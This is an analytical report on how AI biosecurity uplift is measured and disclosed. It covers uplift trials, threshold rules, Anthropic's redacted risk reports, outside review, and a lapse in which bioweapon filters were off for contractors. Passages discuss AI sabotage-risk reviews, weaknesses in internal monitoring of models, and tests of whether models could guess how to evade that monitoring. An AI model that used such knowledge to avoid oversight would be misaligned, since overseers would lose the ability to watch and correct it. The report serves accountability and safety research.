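Larkfield expresses its effect size as a ratio. Two other common measures are the difference, which is 18 percentage points here, and the odds ratio. The odds ratio compares successes per failure in the two groups: (30 ÷ 70) ÷ (12 ÷ 88), or about 3.1. The table adds two more invented trials.

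| Trial | Without the model | With the model | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield's tasks | 12% | 30% | 18 points | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Harder tasks | 1% | 4% | 3 points | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Easier tasks | 50% | 75% | 25 points | 1.5 | 3.0 |

Under Larkfield's rule, which requires the success rate to double, the model crosses the threshold in the first two trials but not the third. Under a rule that requires a gain of 20 percentage points, it crosses only in the third. Both rules are defensible, since a ratio doesn't show how many successes the model adds, and a difference can make a large relative change in something rare look small. Readers who know both success rates can calculate all three figures, but they can't work out the rates from the ratio alone.

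### Novices on computer-based tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, and they answered written questions, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Each was randomly assigned to work with or without AI and typically did one long task. The control group could search the web, and the AI group could also use several models from mid-2025. The questions came from eight public and private benchmarks, and the longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

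Zhang and colleagues report in their abstract that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, but their results section shows that this figure is an odds ratio, with a margin of error from 2.63 to 6.87. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a gain of about 12 points and a ratio of roughly 3.5. A reader who multiplied 5% by 4.16 would expect 21%. The error would be much larger with a higher baseline. From 60%, the same odds ratio would raise accuracy to 86%, only 1.4 times the baseline. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats that assisted novices were 4.16 times more accurate, without explaining that the figure is an odds ratio.

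The gains were large on most benchmarks. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, compared with about 22% for experts without AI. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. However, the models often scored higher on their own than the novices who used them.

On one long virology task, the control group did slightly better than the group with AI (58.2% against 53.4%). Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the published paper behind the task, so participants didn't need to find it, which probably removed much of the AI's advantage. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions. Without these details, readers might have concluded that AI was no help with long tasks. The researchers also disclosed that a few participants found some questions from two public benchmarks online. They stopped collecting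 data early on one benchmark and asked participants not to look at the answers to the other.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their work creates an attention hazard, because it shows that AI can lower the expertise barrier. They argue that publishing was justified because hiding the evidence would hold back better safeguards, training and access controls. They left out operational and instructional detail and reported aggregate results.

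Their argument is convincing for the main result. Companies had already announced extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices. The argument is weaker for a finding about those safeguards. The abstract states that 89.6% of participants "reported little difficulty" getting sensitive information. According to the full text, these participants gave "no indication of difficulty", which could include people who never mentioned safeguards. The abstract's wording encourages attackers more than the evidence warrants, and correcting it would not have deprived defenders of anything.

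### Why researchers use proxy tasks

Answering questions well on a computer doesn't show that someone could do the physical work, but researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report* that studying AI assistance in weapons development, or publishing the study, could inadvertently break national security laws or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. The risk is greatest for real-world uplift studies. Researchers therefore often use proxy tasks, such as making a pharmaceutical or growing low-risk bacteria.

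A proxy may leave out the part of the work where the model helps most. Suppose a project has two stages. Without a model, 20% of people complete the first stage and half of those complete the second, so 10% finish. With a model, 40% complete the first stage and half of those still complete the second, so 20% finish. A trial using a proxy for the first stage would correctly show that the model doubles the project's success rate, while a trial using a proxy for the second would show no uplift.

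To judge a proxy, readers need to know which kinds of work it covers and which it omits. They seldom need the steps themselves.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far, which took place in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. The models' safety classifiers, which block dangerous answers, were switched off. Over eight weeks, participants used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that together resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked alone and were trained only in safety and in using AI. The people who assessed their samples did not know which group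 had produced them.

The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, but two more successes in the AI group would have raised it to about 1.2. The margin of error runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with the models seriously hindering people or more than doubling their success rate. If Larkfield had applied its rule to this result, it could not have ruled out that the models had crossed the threshold.

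Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% and 40%. They calculate that, because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A reader who knew only that the result was "not significant" could mistake this weak evidence for evidence of safety.

Other measures favoured the AI group, which had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and got further at 21 of 22 monitored steps. After seeing the data, the researchers added an analysis that pooled the tasks and put the uplift on a typical task at about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. That is much smaller than the uplift in the computer-based study, even when that study's 4.16 is converted into a ratio of 3.5. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. The comparison is only rough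 because the two trials also differed in their participants, tasks and safeguards.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's results. According to Hong and colleagues, forecasters expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to succeed. In a post for METR (2026), Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial and a co-author of STREAM, reported that several people had since lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat. He also argued that trials must have transparent methods so that policymakers can interpret them.

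In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published in November, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice. The lack of uplift may therefore not be due only to novices lacking hands-on skill that no chatbot can supply. The difference matters for predicting later results, because better models can correct bad advice more easily than they can replace practice. The accuracy of models' advice had already risen by 2026, so the trial is a poor guide to what current models can do.

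Hong and colleagues also describe limits of the proxy tasks. They supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and did not ask participants to combine the tasks into one project. Real attackers would have to do more, so the success rates may overstate what they could achieve. But attackers might also have more than eight weeks and could work together. The measured uplift could be too high or too low, depending on how much AI helps with the parts the trial left out.

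### Turning scores into a verdict

Neither of these trials was designed to determine whether a model had crossed a particular company's threshold. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, July 2026) proposed a way to do this. Most of the team worked at Amazon, and the rest at the consultancy Nemesys Insights. Amazon bases its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons on "material uplift" beyond publicly available research and tools, and the framework defines this phrase numerically.

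Instead of a harmless proxy, the study used plans that nobody would carry out. Participants with limited relevant education wrote plans for fictional attackers, in scenarios that mostly aimed at 100 or more casualties. The study had 527 usable entries from three groups:

- Group A wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second.
- Group B wrote a plan without the model.
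- Group C wrote a plan with the model.

Technical and operational experts scored each plan without knowing whether its writer had used the model. Gupta and colleagues then calculated two gains for each measure:

generative gain = average for C − average for B and A's first day

revisionist gain = average for A's second day − average for A's first day

They count uplift as material if, on at least one measure, both gains are statistically significant and at least 10% of the measure's range. For an estimated probability, 10% of the range is ten percentage points.

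The model must meet three further tests to cross the threshold. Experts must rate at least 10% of the model's instruction as equal to that of a specialist with a PhD, and more than 70% of assisted plans must involve interactive scientific instruction. The experts' estimates of success must exceed levels based on past plots. The table shows each required level in brackets.

| Weapon type | Material uplift | Expert-level instruction (10%) | Estimated chance of delivery | Estimated chance of mass casualties |
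|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% (55%) | 11% (3%) |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% (26%) | 2.6% (4%) |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% (7%) | 21% (2%) |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% (17%) | Not assessed |

All four domains also passed the interactive instruction test, with 96% to 98%, but only the radiological domain met every criterion. Gupta and colleagues report that further training and stronger content filters brought the model below the thresholds before wider deployment.

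These estimates are experts' opinions of written plans, not measurements of what anyone could do. The framework is unusually easy to criticise because its rules are public. Requiring both a generative and a revisionist gain guards against false alarms, but an attacker needs only one kind of help. A model that was excellent at writing plans from scratch but useless at revising them would not count as giving material uplift. The two-gain requirement matters for the radiological verdict, where Gupta and colleagues describe a significant generative gain in the text but do not mention a revisionist one. Readers have to look for the revisionist result in a colour-coded chart.

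The revisionist comparison has another weakness. Group A had extra hours on the second day to improve its plans, and no group revised its plans without the model. Any improvement might therefore come partly from the extra time.

The ten-point rule can also miss large changes in rare outcomes. If the estimated chance of mass casualties rose from 1% to 9%, it would be nine times as high, but the rise would not count as material uplift. Gupta and colleagues mainly report differences between groups rather than the control groups' scores, so readers can't calculate most of the ratios.

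The levels based on past plots are the most debatable part. In the researchers' database, about 55% of chemical plots led to the use of an agent, compared with 3 of 42 radiological plots (7%). The researchers used these rates as the required chances of delivery, so the rule is most lenient towards models that help with the weapons past attackers found easiest to use. The radiological result would not have crossed the threshold if the chemical level had applied to it.

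### Testing the Forum's advice

The Frontier Model Forum recommends keeping the detailed methods of uplift studies within trusted networks or fully private. As of September 2026, its *Publications* list included no revision of this advice.

The laboratory trial departed from it, although the Forum had helped pay for the trial. Hong and colleagues published detailed task descriptions, success criteria, their registration, their analysis plan and their code. An advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts, including one representative of the Forum, had assessed the risks and authorised publication. Such a board is a better safeguard than a blanket rule because its members can consider what a particular method would reveal.

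| Detail | Who published it | Use to critics | Use to attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' background | All three teams | Compare them with the threshold's actor class | Almost none |
| Success rates for each group | Hong and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues | Calculate a difference, ratio or odds ratio | Almost none |
| Rule for reaching a verdict | Gupta and colleagues | Contest the level | Almost none |
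| Names of the models | Hong and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues | Repeat the trial or judge whether it is out of date | Some, if the model did well |
| Outline of the tasks | All three teams | Judge what the proxy leaves out | More as the detail increases |
| Results for each step | Hong and colleagues | See partial progress | Some, because they show where novices fail |
| Full plans or conversations | None | Check the marking and the model's advice | Potentially a great deal |

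Most of the criticisms above depend on the first three rows, which contain nothing about how to make a weapon. The Forum's phrase "in-depth methods" is too broad if it covers a rule for combining scores or the fact that nobody revised a plan without the model.

Caution is more reasonable when publishing results for each step. If three of 22 steps defeated most novices, identifying them would pick out one of 1,540 possible combinations, or about 10.6 bits of information. The laboratory tasks were harmless and used common techniques, so disclosing their step results probably gave attackers little. For a more sensitive proxy, researchers could number the steps without naming them. Readers would still see results such as the AI group getting further at 21 of 22 steps.

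Gupta and colleagues did not name their model, which made sense while it could still give radiological uplift. After the fixes, naming it would have let outsiders check whether its safety report mentioned the result, though it might also have encouraged attackers to try to bypass the new safeguards. The researchers could at least have published the scores from the second round of testing. They did name the agent in each scenario, which readers did not need to judge the statistics. A general category and an expert's attestation that the scenario was realistic would have been enough.

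## Anthropic's redacted risk reports and what outside reviewers could judge

Deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release requires an argument based on both its test scores and the state of the company's safeguards. Anthropic publishes this argument in its risk reports, which came out in February and August 2026. Its current policy requires a report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some that only its staff use. The public gets a redacted version, while many employees and some outside reviewers have seen more, so we can compare what people could judge with and without the hidden parts.

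### The rules for redaction

Anthropic lists four grounds for redacting a risk report:

- legal compliance, for example with export controls, national security restrictions or contracts;
- intellectual property, including trade secrets and details of how it trains its models;
- public safety, if someone could exploit the information to cause harm;
- the privacy of individuals.

Anthropic writes that its reasons for redaction "include but are not limited to" these four. Only the public safety reason is mainly about disclosure uplift. A contract can oblige the company to redact information that would be harmless to publish, and the company chooses which contracts to sign.

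In a pilot report on the model Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) gave two narrower grounds for redaction: the text would directly increase the risk of misuse, or it would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. The current intellectual property ground doesn't require Anthropic to weigh the public benefit. An outside reviewer has to do so, but many reports may never get a full outside review.

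Since version 3.4 of the policy took effect in July 2026, Anthropic has had to disclose that each redaction exists. It also aims to give a brief reason for each, though it warns that many reasons will be very general. Disclosure without a reason can convey little. For example, the February report's contents list includes the entry "[Appendix redacted]", and readers can't tell from this alone whether the appendix is about weapons, security or something else.

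Larkfield could help readers by marking a missing paragraph with a short label, such as "public safety; concerns the biological weapons threshold; does not affect the verdict". If the four grounds for redaction were equally likely, naming one would convey 2 bits of information, none of it about how to make a weapon. Readers would know which conclusion to treat with caution and which kind of reviewer could check it.

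Anthropic also relies on its employees to object if the public version leaves out too much. Under version 3.0 of its policy, it promised the unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises that report to at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted version to the rest, because some information may matter to the risk assessment but be too sensitive to share across a growing company. Two hundred is still a lot of potential critics, but the policy sets only their number, so Anthropic could comply without including anyone who works on biological risk.

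### When outside review is compulsory

Anthropic must arrange a full outside review only if a report is "significantly redacted" and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. Redactions are significant if they omit information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important, so that someone with only the public version "could not meaningfully assess" whether to agree. This definition is very close to that of a material redaction. The decision belongs to Anthropic's own chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board, or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company.

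Both conditions date from version 3.0 and still apply. Anthropic could therefore redact most of its argument about weapons without an outside review, as long as none of its models had crossed the research threshold. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that in August the company believed AI had sped up its research significantly but had not yet doubled its pace. Even extensive redactions in Anthropic's risk report would therefore not have required a review.

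Because of this link, rewording the research threshold also changes when Anthropic needs a reviewer. Suppose AI tools would double the pace of progress, but a shortage of chips halves it again. Under the July wording, the threshold isn't crossed, because the overall pace stays the same. That may be right for a threshold meant to detect runaway progress, but errors in the report on those models could be just as dangerous, and the report just as hard for outsiders to check, as if chips had been plentiful.

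The Trust can now fill part of this gap. Since version 3.2, in April 2026, it has been able to request a public or private review of a whole report or of particular sections, and the reviewers need its approval. It could, for example, ask a biologist to examine only the weapons sections. The Trust had not requested a review when The Next Web and Mowshowitz wrote about the August report, and Mowshowitz thought it should request one for at least the next report.

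Anthropic has done more than its policy requires. METR reviewed part of the February report even though Anthropic judged in that report that its best model was far from fully automating research. The company describes outside review as an experiment for which no well-established organisations or procedures exist. That is a fair reason not to promise a review of every page, but not a good reason to make review of a weapons argument depend on progress in AI research. A better rule would require review of any section with significant redactions, whichever threshold it concerns.

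### What reviewers see and what they report

In a full review, Anthropic gives the reviewers the report within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and asks the reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days. It may redact their copy only to obey the law or protect its legal rights. It specifically rules out withholding information from them because the information is sensitive or might leak.

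The reviewers comment on whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, where they disagree and how the company could reduce the risks. They also answer four questions about the redactions, without revealing what is behind them:

| Subject | What the reviewers tell the public |
|---|---|
| Scope | What kinds of material Anthropic redacted, and how much |
| Justification | Whether they agree with the stated reasons |
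| Balance | Whether the redactions fairly weigh the company's interests against the public's |
| Materiality | Whether any redaction matters to a point on which they disagree with the report |

The question about materiality is too narrow. Suppose a reviewer agrees that Larkfield's model is below its threshold, but only because of a test that Larkfield redacted. The public can't assess that conclusion without the test. Yet the reviewer can truthfully answer that no redaction was material to a disagreement, because they don't disagree with the report. It would be better to ask reviewers whether they would have reached the same conclusion from the public version alone.

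Version 3.4 also lets Anthropic split a report among several reviewers, as long as every part has at least one reviewer. This makes sense for a document that covers both biology and computer security, but arguments in one field can depend on the other. For example, a conclusion about weapons can depend on the filters that block dangerous answers, on protection against theft and on who can use the model without filters. At least one reviewer should therefore read the whole report to check that the parts fit together.

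Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff. They must keep secrets such as a model's size, cost and architecture, but can otherwise publish what they like, including concerns about how Anthropic treated them.

### The public argument about weapons

In February, Anthropic wrote 17 pages about non-novel chemical and biological weapons and seven about novel ones, using a different kind of argument for each.

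For non-novel weapons, Anthropic accepted that Claude Opus 4.6 knew a great deal of biology and chemistry, and argued that safeguards kept the risk "very low but not negligible". These safeguards included real-time filters, searches for widely available ways around the filters, vetting of users exempt from them, and security against theft. For novel weapons, Anthropic argued that the model was not capable enough to give uplift to well-resourced groups, or to give novices enough help to develop such a weapon. It rated this risk as low, with substantial uncertainty, and the only current safeguard it listed was continued monitoring of the model's abilities.

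Readers therefore need different facts to check the two verdicts. If a company argues that its safeguards reduce the risk, readers need to know how much of the traffic they cover and how often they fail. If it argues that the model's capabilities are weak, readers need to know how it tested the model and against whom. The company can supply most of these facts without describing a weapon.

By August, Anthropic's argument about novel weapons had changed. A Benzinga story on Webull reports that the company rated both weapons risks as low, again with substantial uncertainty about novel weapons. According to The Next Web, Anthropic wrote that its models may give significant uplift to the relevant attackers but do not meet the threshold, which since its rewording in May has required a model to substitute for scarce experts. This admission is uncomfortable but useful, because it shows readers that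 the verdict depends heavily on how Anthropic worded the threshold.

Anthropic also published estimates of how likely a catastrophe with a novel weapon is. Mowshowitz describes a chain of three steps, which the table multiplies together:

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A given threat actor makes an attempt | 1% | 10% |
| The attempt produces a weapon | 1% | 10% |
| The weapon is used within a decade, deliberately or by accident | 5% | 20% |
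| All three | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 500 |

Mowshowitz reports overall estimates from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, and asks how many threat actors Anthropic has in mind. Both estimates are ten times the product for a single actor, which suggests about ten actors. This number is harmless, but it shows that published figures can reveal another that readers had not noticed. Before a company publishes a calculation with a missing term, it should check whether readers could work out that term.

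The estimates are also easy to contest. Mowshowitz thinks a large state that expected to succeed would be much more likely to try than Anthropic assumes. If each of ten actors had a 50% chance of making an attempt, and the other high estimates stayed the same, the risk would rise from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 10 per decade. He also argues that the chance of success should depend on how much the AI helps. If a model doubled that chance, the high estimate would double to about 1 in 25. These calculations require no knowledge of biology and would not help an attacker.

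Outside reviewers can challenge some of the reasoning in the same way. Anthropic considers it unlikely that an attacker could get much out of a single conversation, partly because its models have poor strategic judgement. Mowshowitz replies that an attacker might be stuck on one problem, so a single answer could help a lot. A reader needs to know that Anthropic's argument depends on strategic judgement to see why this objection matters, but doesn't need to know which problem might hold the attacker up.

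### What METR could judge with access

METR has reviewed three of Anthropic's risk assessments with access to material that the public could not see. None of the assessments concerned weapons, but the reviews are still the best evidence of what that access adds to a review, because the same policy governs redactions on every subject.

Anthropic published the first review alongside the 2025 pilot report, which assessed whether Claude Opus 4 might cause a catastrophe by acting against its developers' wishes. Anthropic gave METR all the redacted text and also showed it to technical employees, including an internal team whose job was to challenge the report.

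METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) examines Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work, including the report's redactions. METR found that the report generally presented the evidence clearly, although more analysis would have improved some parts. METR had read the unredacted report. A reader with only the public version could have said that the argument was clear, but not whether the redacted passages supported it.

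The May review was more critical. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined the part of the February risk report in which Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low. It concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim.

METR had no specific redactions to comment on in that section, but it noted that the section relied substantially on non-public evidence. This is a weakness in Anthropic's rules, which count redactions but not evidence left out of both versions of a report. Suppose Larkfield bases a verdict on a staff survey. If it includes the results in the full report and redacts them in the public one, the omission counts towards "significantly redacted". If it mentions the survey but leaves the results out of both versions, it has redacted nothing. The public knows equally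 little either way, but in the second case reviewers who read only the unredacted report don't see the results either.

Anthropic could fix this by counting all the non-public evidence its verdict depends on, wherever that evidence is. METR could assess the section because Anthropic gave it other non-public materials as well as the report, and a right to read the unredacted report would not have been enough.

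### What outsiders could judge without access

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 contained the public evidence that the model had not crossed the novel-weapons threshold. The outside reviewers who examined this evidence in September 2026 agreed with the conclusion but found three weaknesses in the evidence.

Much of the evidence came from a few experts who had worked with the model and judged how helpful it was. The reviewers thought that some of these exercises might have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three had assessed the model's usefulness for chemical weapons. Suppose that one in five qualified experts would have recognised a dangerous ability. The chance that a panel would include none of them is 0.8³, or about 51%, for a panel of three and about 11% for a panel of ten. Readers who know the size of the panel can judge how reassuring its agreement is, and an attacker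 would learn nothing from it.

The reviewers also doubted whether one automated test, on designing biological sequences, had shown the model's full ability. Anthropic told human participants to spend no more than two to three hours on the task. The model had two hours of tool use, a specialised processor and a million tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write). At the prices the reviewers give, the tokens cost about $50, while two to three hours of a specialist's time cost between $300 and $750. The reviewers estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources overall. They asked Anthropic to give the model more computing power, show how its score changed with more computing power, or explain the limit.

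Anthropic could probably answer this criticism by publishing a graph of scores against computing power. If the score was still rising at the million-token limit, Anthropic had underestimated the model, but if it had levelled off well before then, the limit did not matter. The graph would also show attackers how much computing power was worth buying, which is a small risk if the model does well. In that case, Anthropic could publish only whether the score was still rising at the limit.

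The remaining weakness, which more public detail could not have fixed, was that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological risks, although it had given outside organisations a version of the model similar to the final one to assess other risks. The reviewers found this highly concerning because so much of the case depended on subjective judgements. At a minimum, they wanted an outside assessor to see all the non-public data behind the verdict, ask follow-up questions and publish a conclusion. As an example, they cited SecureBio's report on a recent Anthropic risk report.

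The reviewers' agreement was weaker evidence because their access was limited. They could confirm that the verdict followed from what Anthropic had published, but not that the experts' notes supported the summary or that the company had not left out a more alarming result. SecureBio would be well placed to check both because it employs biologists and builds its own tests. A good review would state whether the unpublished notes contained any evidence against the verdict.

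### The filters that were not running

The most important fact about weapons in the August report was that the filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on contractors' conversations with Anthropic's models. Anthropic pays these contractors through outside vendors to talk to the models and rate the answers. The Next Web reports that the filters ran on none of this traffic from May 2025 to April 2026, when about 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. A marker intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so Anthropic's usual reviews did not cover the conversations.

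Many of the vendors did not screen workers well enough to stop even the less capable attackers that the non-novel threshold describes. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job at one of these vendors, for instance as a red-teamer.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic used another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to search everything that people had typed during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

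| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | How many staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | Not stated |
| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Other | 62 | All |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, only a few conversations that might have had both good and bad uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

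Outsiders can use these figures to test that conclusion. If 30 randomly chosen transcripts out of 378 contain no misuse, up to about 35 of the 378 could still contain some, at 95% confidence. That possibility matters more than usual here because Anthropic had itself named red-teaming as a job through which an attacker could have got in. Red-teamers are supposed to ask dangerous questions, so an attacker in that job would have had a ready excuse for asking them. Staff should have read all 378, which would have taken a small team a few days.

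The counts also can't show how many dangerous conversations Sonnet 5 missed. Anthropic could measure this by planting invented ones among the real transcripts, and it could publish the share that the model caught without describing any of them.

These facts are dates, numbers of people and conversations, and a description of what was switched off, none of which is operational. Yet they undermined the rating Anthropic had published in February, which put the risk from non-novel weapons at very low, mainly because of the company's safeguards. In August, Anthropic wrote that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and raised its assessment of the risk at the time of that report to low.

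The disclosure could have helped an attacker a little, because it pointed to contractors as a way in and some other companies may still have the same gap. Anthropic explained that it discloses such failures partly so that other developers will check for them. It was right to fix its own gap before publishing, which it had done by August. It would be safer still to warn the other main developers privately a few weeks before publishing.

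METR could not have found this gap in February just by reading the unredacted risk report, because the report didn't mention it. A reviewer might have found it by asking for a list of everyone who could use the models without filters and checking that list against the company's systems. The second failure in the August report supports the same point. A few contractors had obtained a key that let them use several models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, this included access to Mythos Preview, one of the most capable models, without the biological filters. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip.

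### Redactions in the August report

The August report also contains a redaction that seems well justified. Anthropic monitors how its models behave when they work inside the company. According to the technology blog rud.is (2026), Anthropic acknowledges in the public report that this monitoring misses some of the models' work and has simple weaknesses that could disable it. Anthropic described the weaknesses only in the unredacted version, to keep them out of search engines and training data.

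The readers Anthropic had in mind include future AI models, which might learn from the report how to avoid being watched. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic tested whether current models already knew how by asking several, including Mythos 5, to guess the most important weaknesses in the monitoring, and they did not name them. A METR employee spent three weeks looking for flaws and found several new ones, but none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about.

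Readers therefore know that serious weaknesses exist, roughly how they rank and why the details are missing. They can reasonably lower their confidence in the monitoring, but they can't tell whether Anthropic is fixing the weaknesses. The company could number each weakness and publish the date it was fixed, without describing any of them.

Anthropic also redacted an entire incident, which is harder to defend. It had given a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether part of the draft report misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. After 24 minutes, the model wrote that the section was candid and largely faithful. But it objected to this redaction because the incident was among the most informative about how Anthropic's models behave, and it argued that the company could have published a more abstract account. Anthropic published this criticism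 and called it fair, but kept the redaction.

Mythos 5 was hardly an independent reviewer, as it acknowledged, because the section was about whether models like it can be trusted. A model trained by Anthropic might also share the company's blind spots. Its objection deserves more weight than its praise because the objection went against the company's decision. The objection also gave readers reason to think that the missing incident was important and that a safer version was possible, which an ordinary redaction notice would not have done. Mowshowitz's favourable view of the report is conditional on the redacted material not changing things much, which is a sensible way to read any report with a redaction that might be important.

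In an April report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it would ask everyone who reviewed the redacted text, inside or outside the company, whether the redactions were appropriate. Publishing their answers next to each redaction, as Anthropic did with the model's criticism, would help readers.

Late in 2026, outside evaluators began to work inside the companies. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, including METR, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. Evaluators with this access could find a gap like the one with the contractors, because they aren't limited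 to what a company thought to include in a report. But both developers still decide on at least some of the redactions, so each evaluator should say whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions, as SecureBio already does.

### Applying the five checks

| Accountability check | Readers of the public reports | Reviewers with access |
|---|---|---|
| Tell whether a model crossed the threshold | Can follow the argument but not verify the experts' judgements | Can verify them if they see the underlying evidence |
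| Notice whether someone moved the threshold | Can compare the published policies | Have little advantage |
| Judge whether the tests measure the capability | Can criticise the number of experts and the model's resources | Can also examine the tasks and the experts' notes |
| Contest the level | Can recalculate the risk with different assumptions | Have little advantage |
| Compare developers | Can't do much, as rivals publish less about failed safeguards | Can do so only if they have access to several companies and permission to publish |

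Publishing the rationale works best for the two checks on which reviewers have little advantage over other readers. Without any secret material, readers could see that the novel-weapons verdict depended on a new wording, and could dispute the estimates behind the verdict.

Telling whether a model crossed the threshold is harder. Anthropic's case on novel weapons relies on experts' impressions, so readers have no score to check against a pass mark. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 could conclude only that it was "unlikely" to have crossed the threshold. This difficulty comes partly from how Anthropic designs its evaluations, and disclosing more of the same evidence would only partly solve it.

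Comparisons between developers suffer most. The Next Web points out that no rival has published anything comparable about failures in its own safeguards. A reader who ranked companies by the number of failures they disclosed would conclude that Anthropic was the most careless, when it may only be the most open. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, welcomes the risk reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. An evaluator working inside several companies could ask each of them the same question, such as whether its filters cover contractors, and publish the yes-or-no answers.

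### Whether chosen reviewers can stand in for the public

Critics can object that a reviewer chosen by the developer is no substitute for public scrutiny. Suppose ten organisations are competent to review Larkfield's report, and three of them would object to it. A random choice would have a 30% chance of producing an objection, but if Larkfield knows the field, it can choose one of the other seven. A reviewer may also soften its criticism to keep its access. Anthropic's policy excludes organisations that depend entirely on working with companies like Anthropic, but even an organisation with other sources of income has access to lose when its staff work inside two leading developers.

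The best reply is that some details can't be opened to public scrutiny. Nobody should publish a list of the steps at which amateurs fail, so either a reviewer checks it privately or no outsider does. The public can also criticize a reviewer who publishes reasons. METR has shown that a reviewer with privileged access can say publicly that the company has not made its case. Because Anthropic could have picked someone more lenient, that criticism is stronger evidence than approval from the same reviewer would have been.

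This reply is convincing only for material that is actually hazardous. It gives Anthropic no reason to withhold the number of experts, the computing power a model had or the share of traffic its filters covered. If a company treats a review as permission to publish less, readers lose facts they could use to check the reviewer. Reviewers should list the redactions they think the company could safely lift, and the company should either lift them or explain why not.

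The objection is also weaker if someone other than Anthropic chooses the reviewer. The Trust can already veto Anthropic's choice and request a review, so it would be a small step to let the Trust choose the reviewer itself and allow Anthropic to object only to conflicts of interest. The Trust should also request a review of the weapons sections and ask for the results to be public. Under the current rules, it could request a private review, and readers might then not learn what the reviewer had found or whether the redactions had hidden it.

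## What the law lets developers redact

Anthropic wrote its own redaction rules and can change them, but legislators have begun to limit that freedom. California's SB 53 is already in force. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day, but developers have until 2028 to publish a framework and hire an auditor, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission.

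These rules grew out of an unenforceable promise that sixteen AI companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The companies agreed to set thresholds for severe risks and to be open about how they applied them. They made exceptions for information that would increase risk, and for sensitive commercial information if the harm from disclosing it would be out of proportion to the benefit to society. They were still supposed to share more detail with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

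The three state laws require developers to keep the public part of that promise but mostly omit the rest, so no official automatically receives what a developer redacts. Under the EU code, by contrast, the regulator, the AI Office, receives almost everything, while the public may get only a summary.

### What developers must publish

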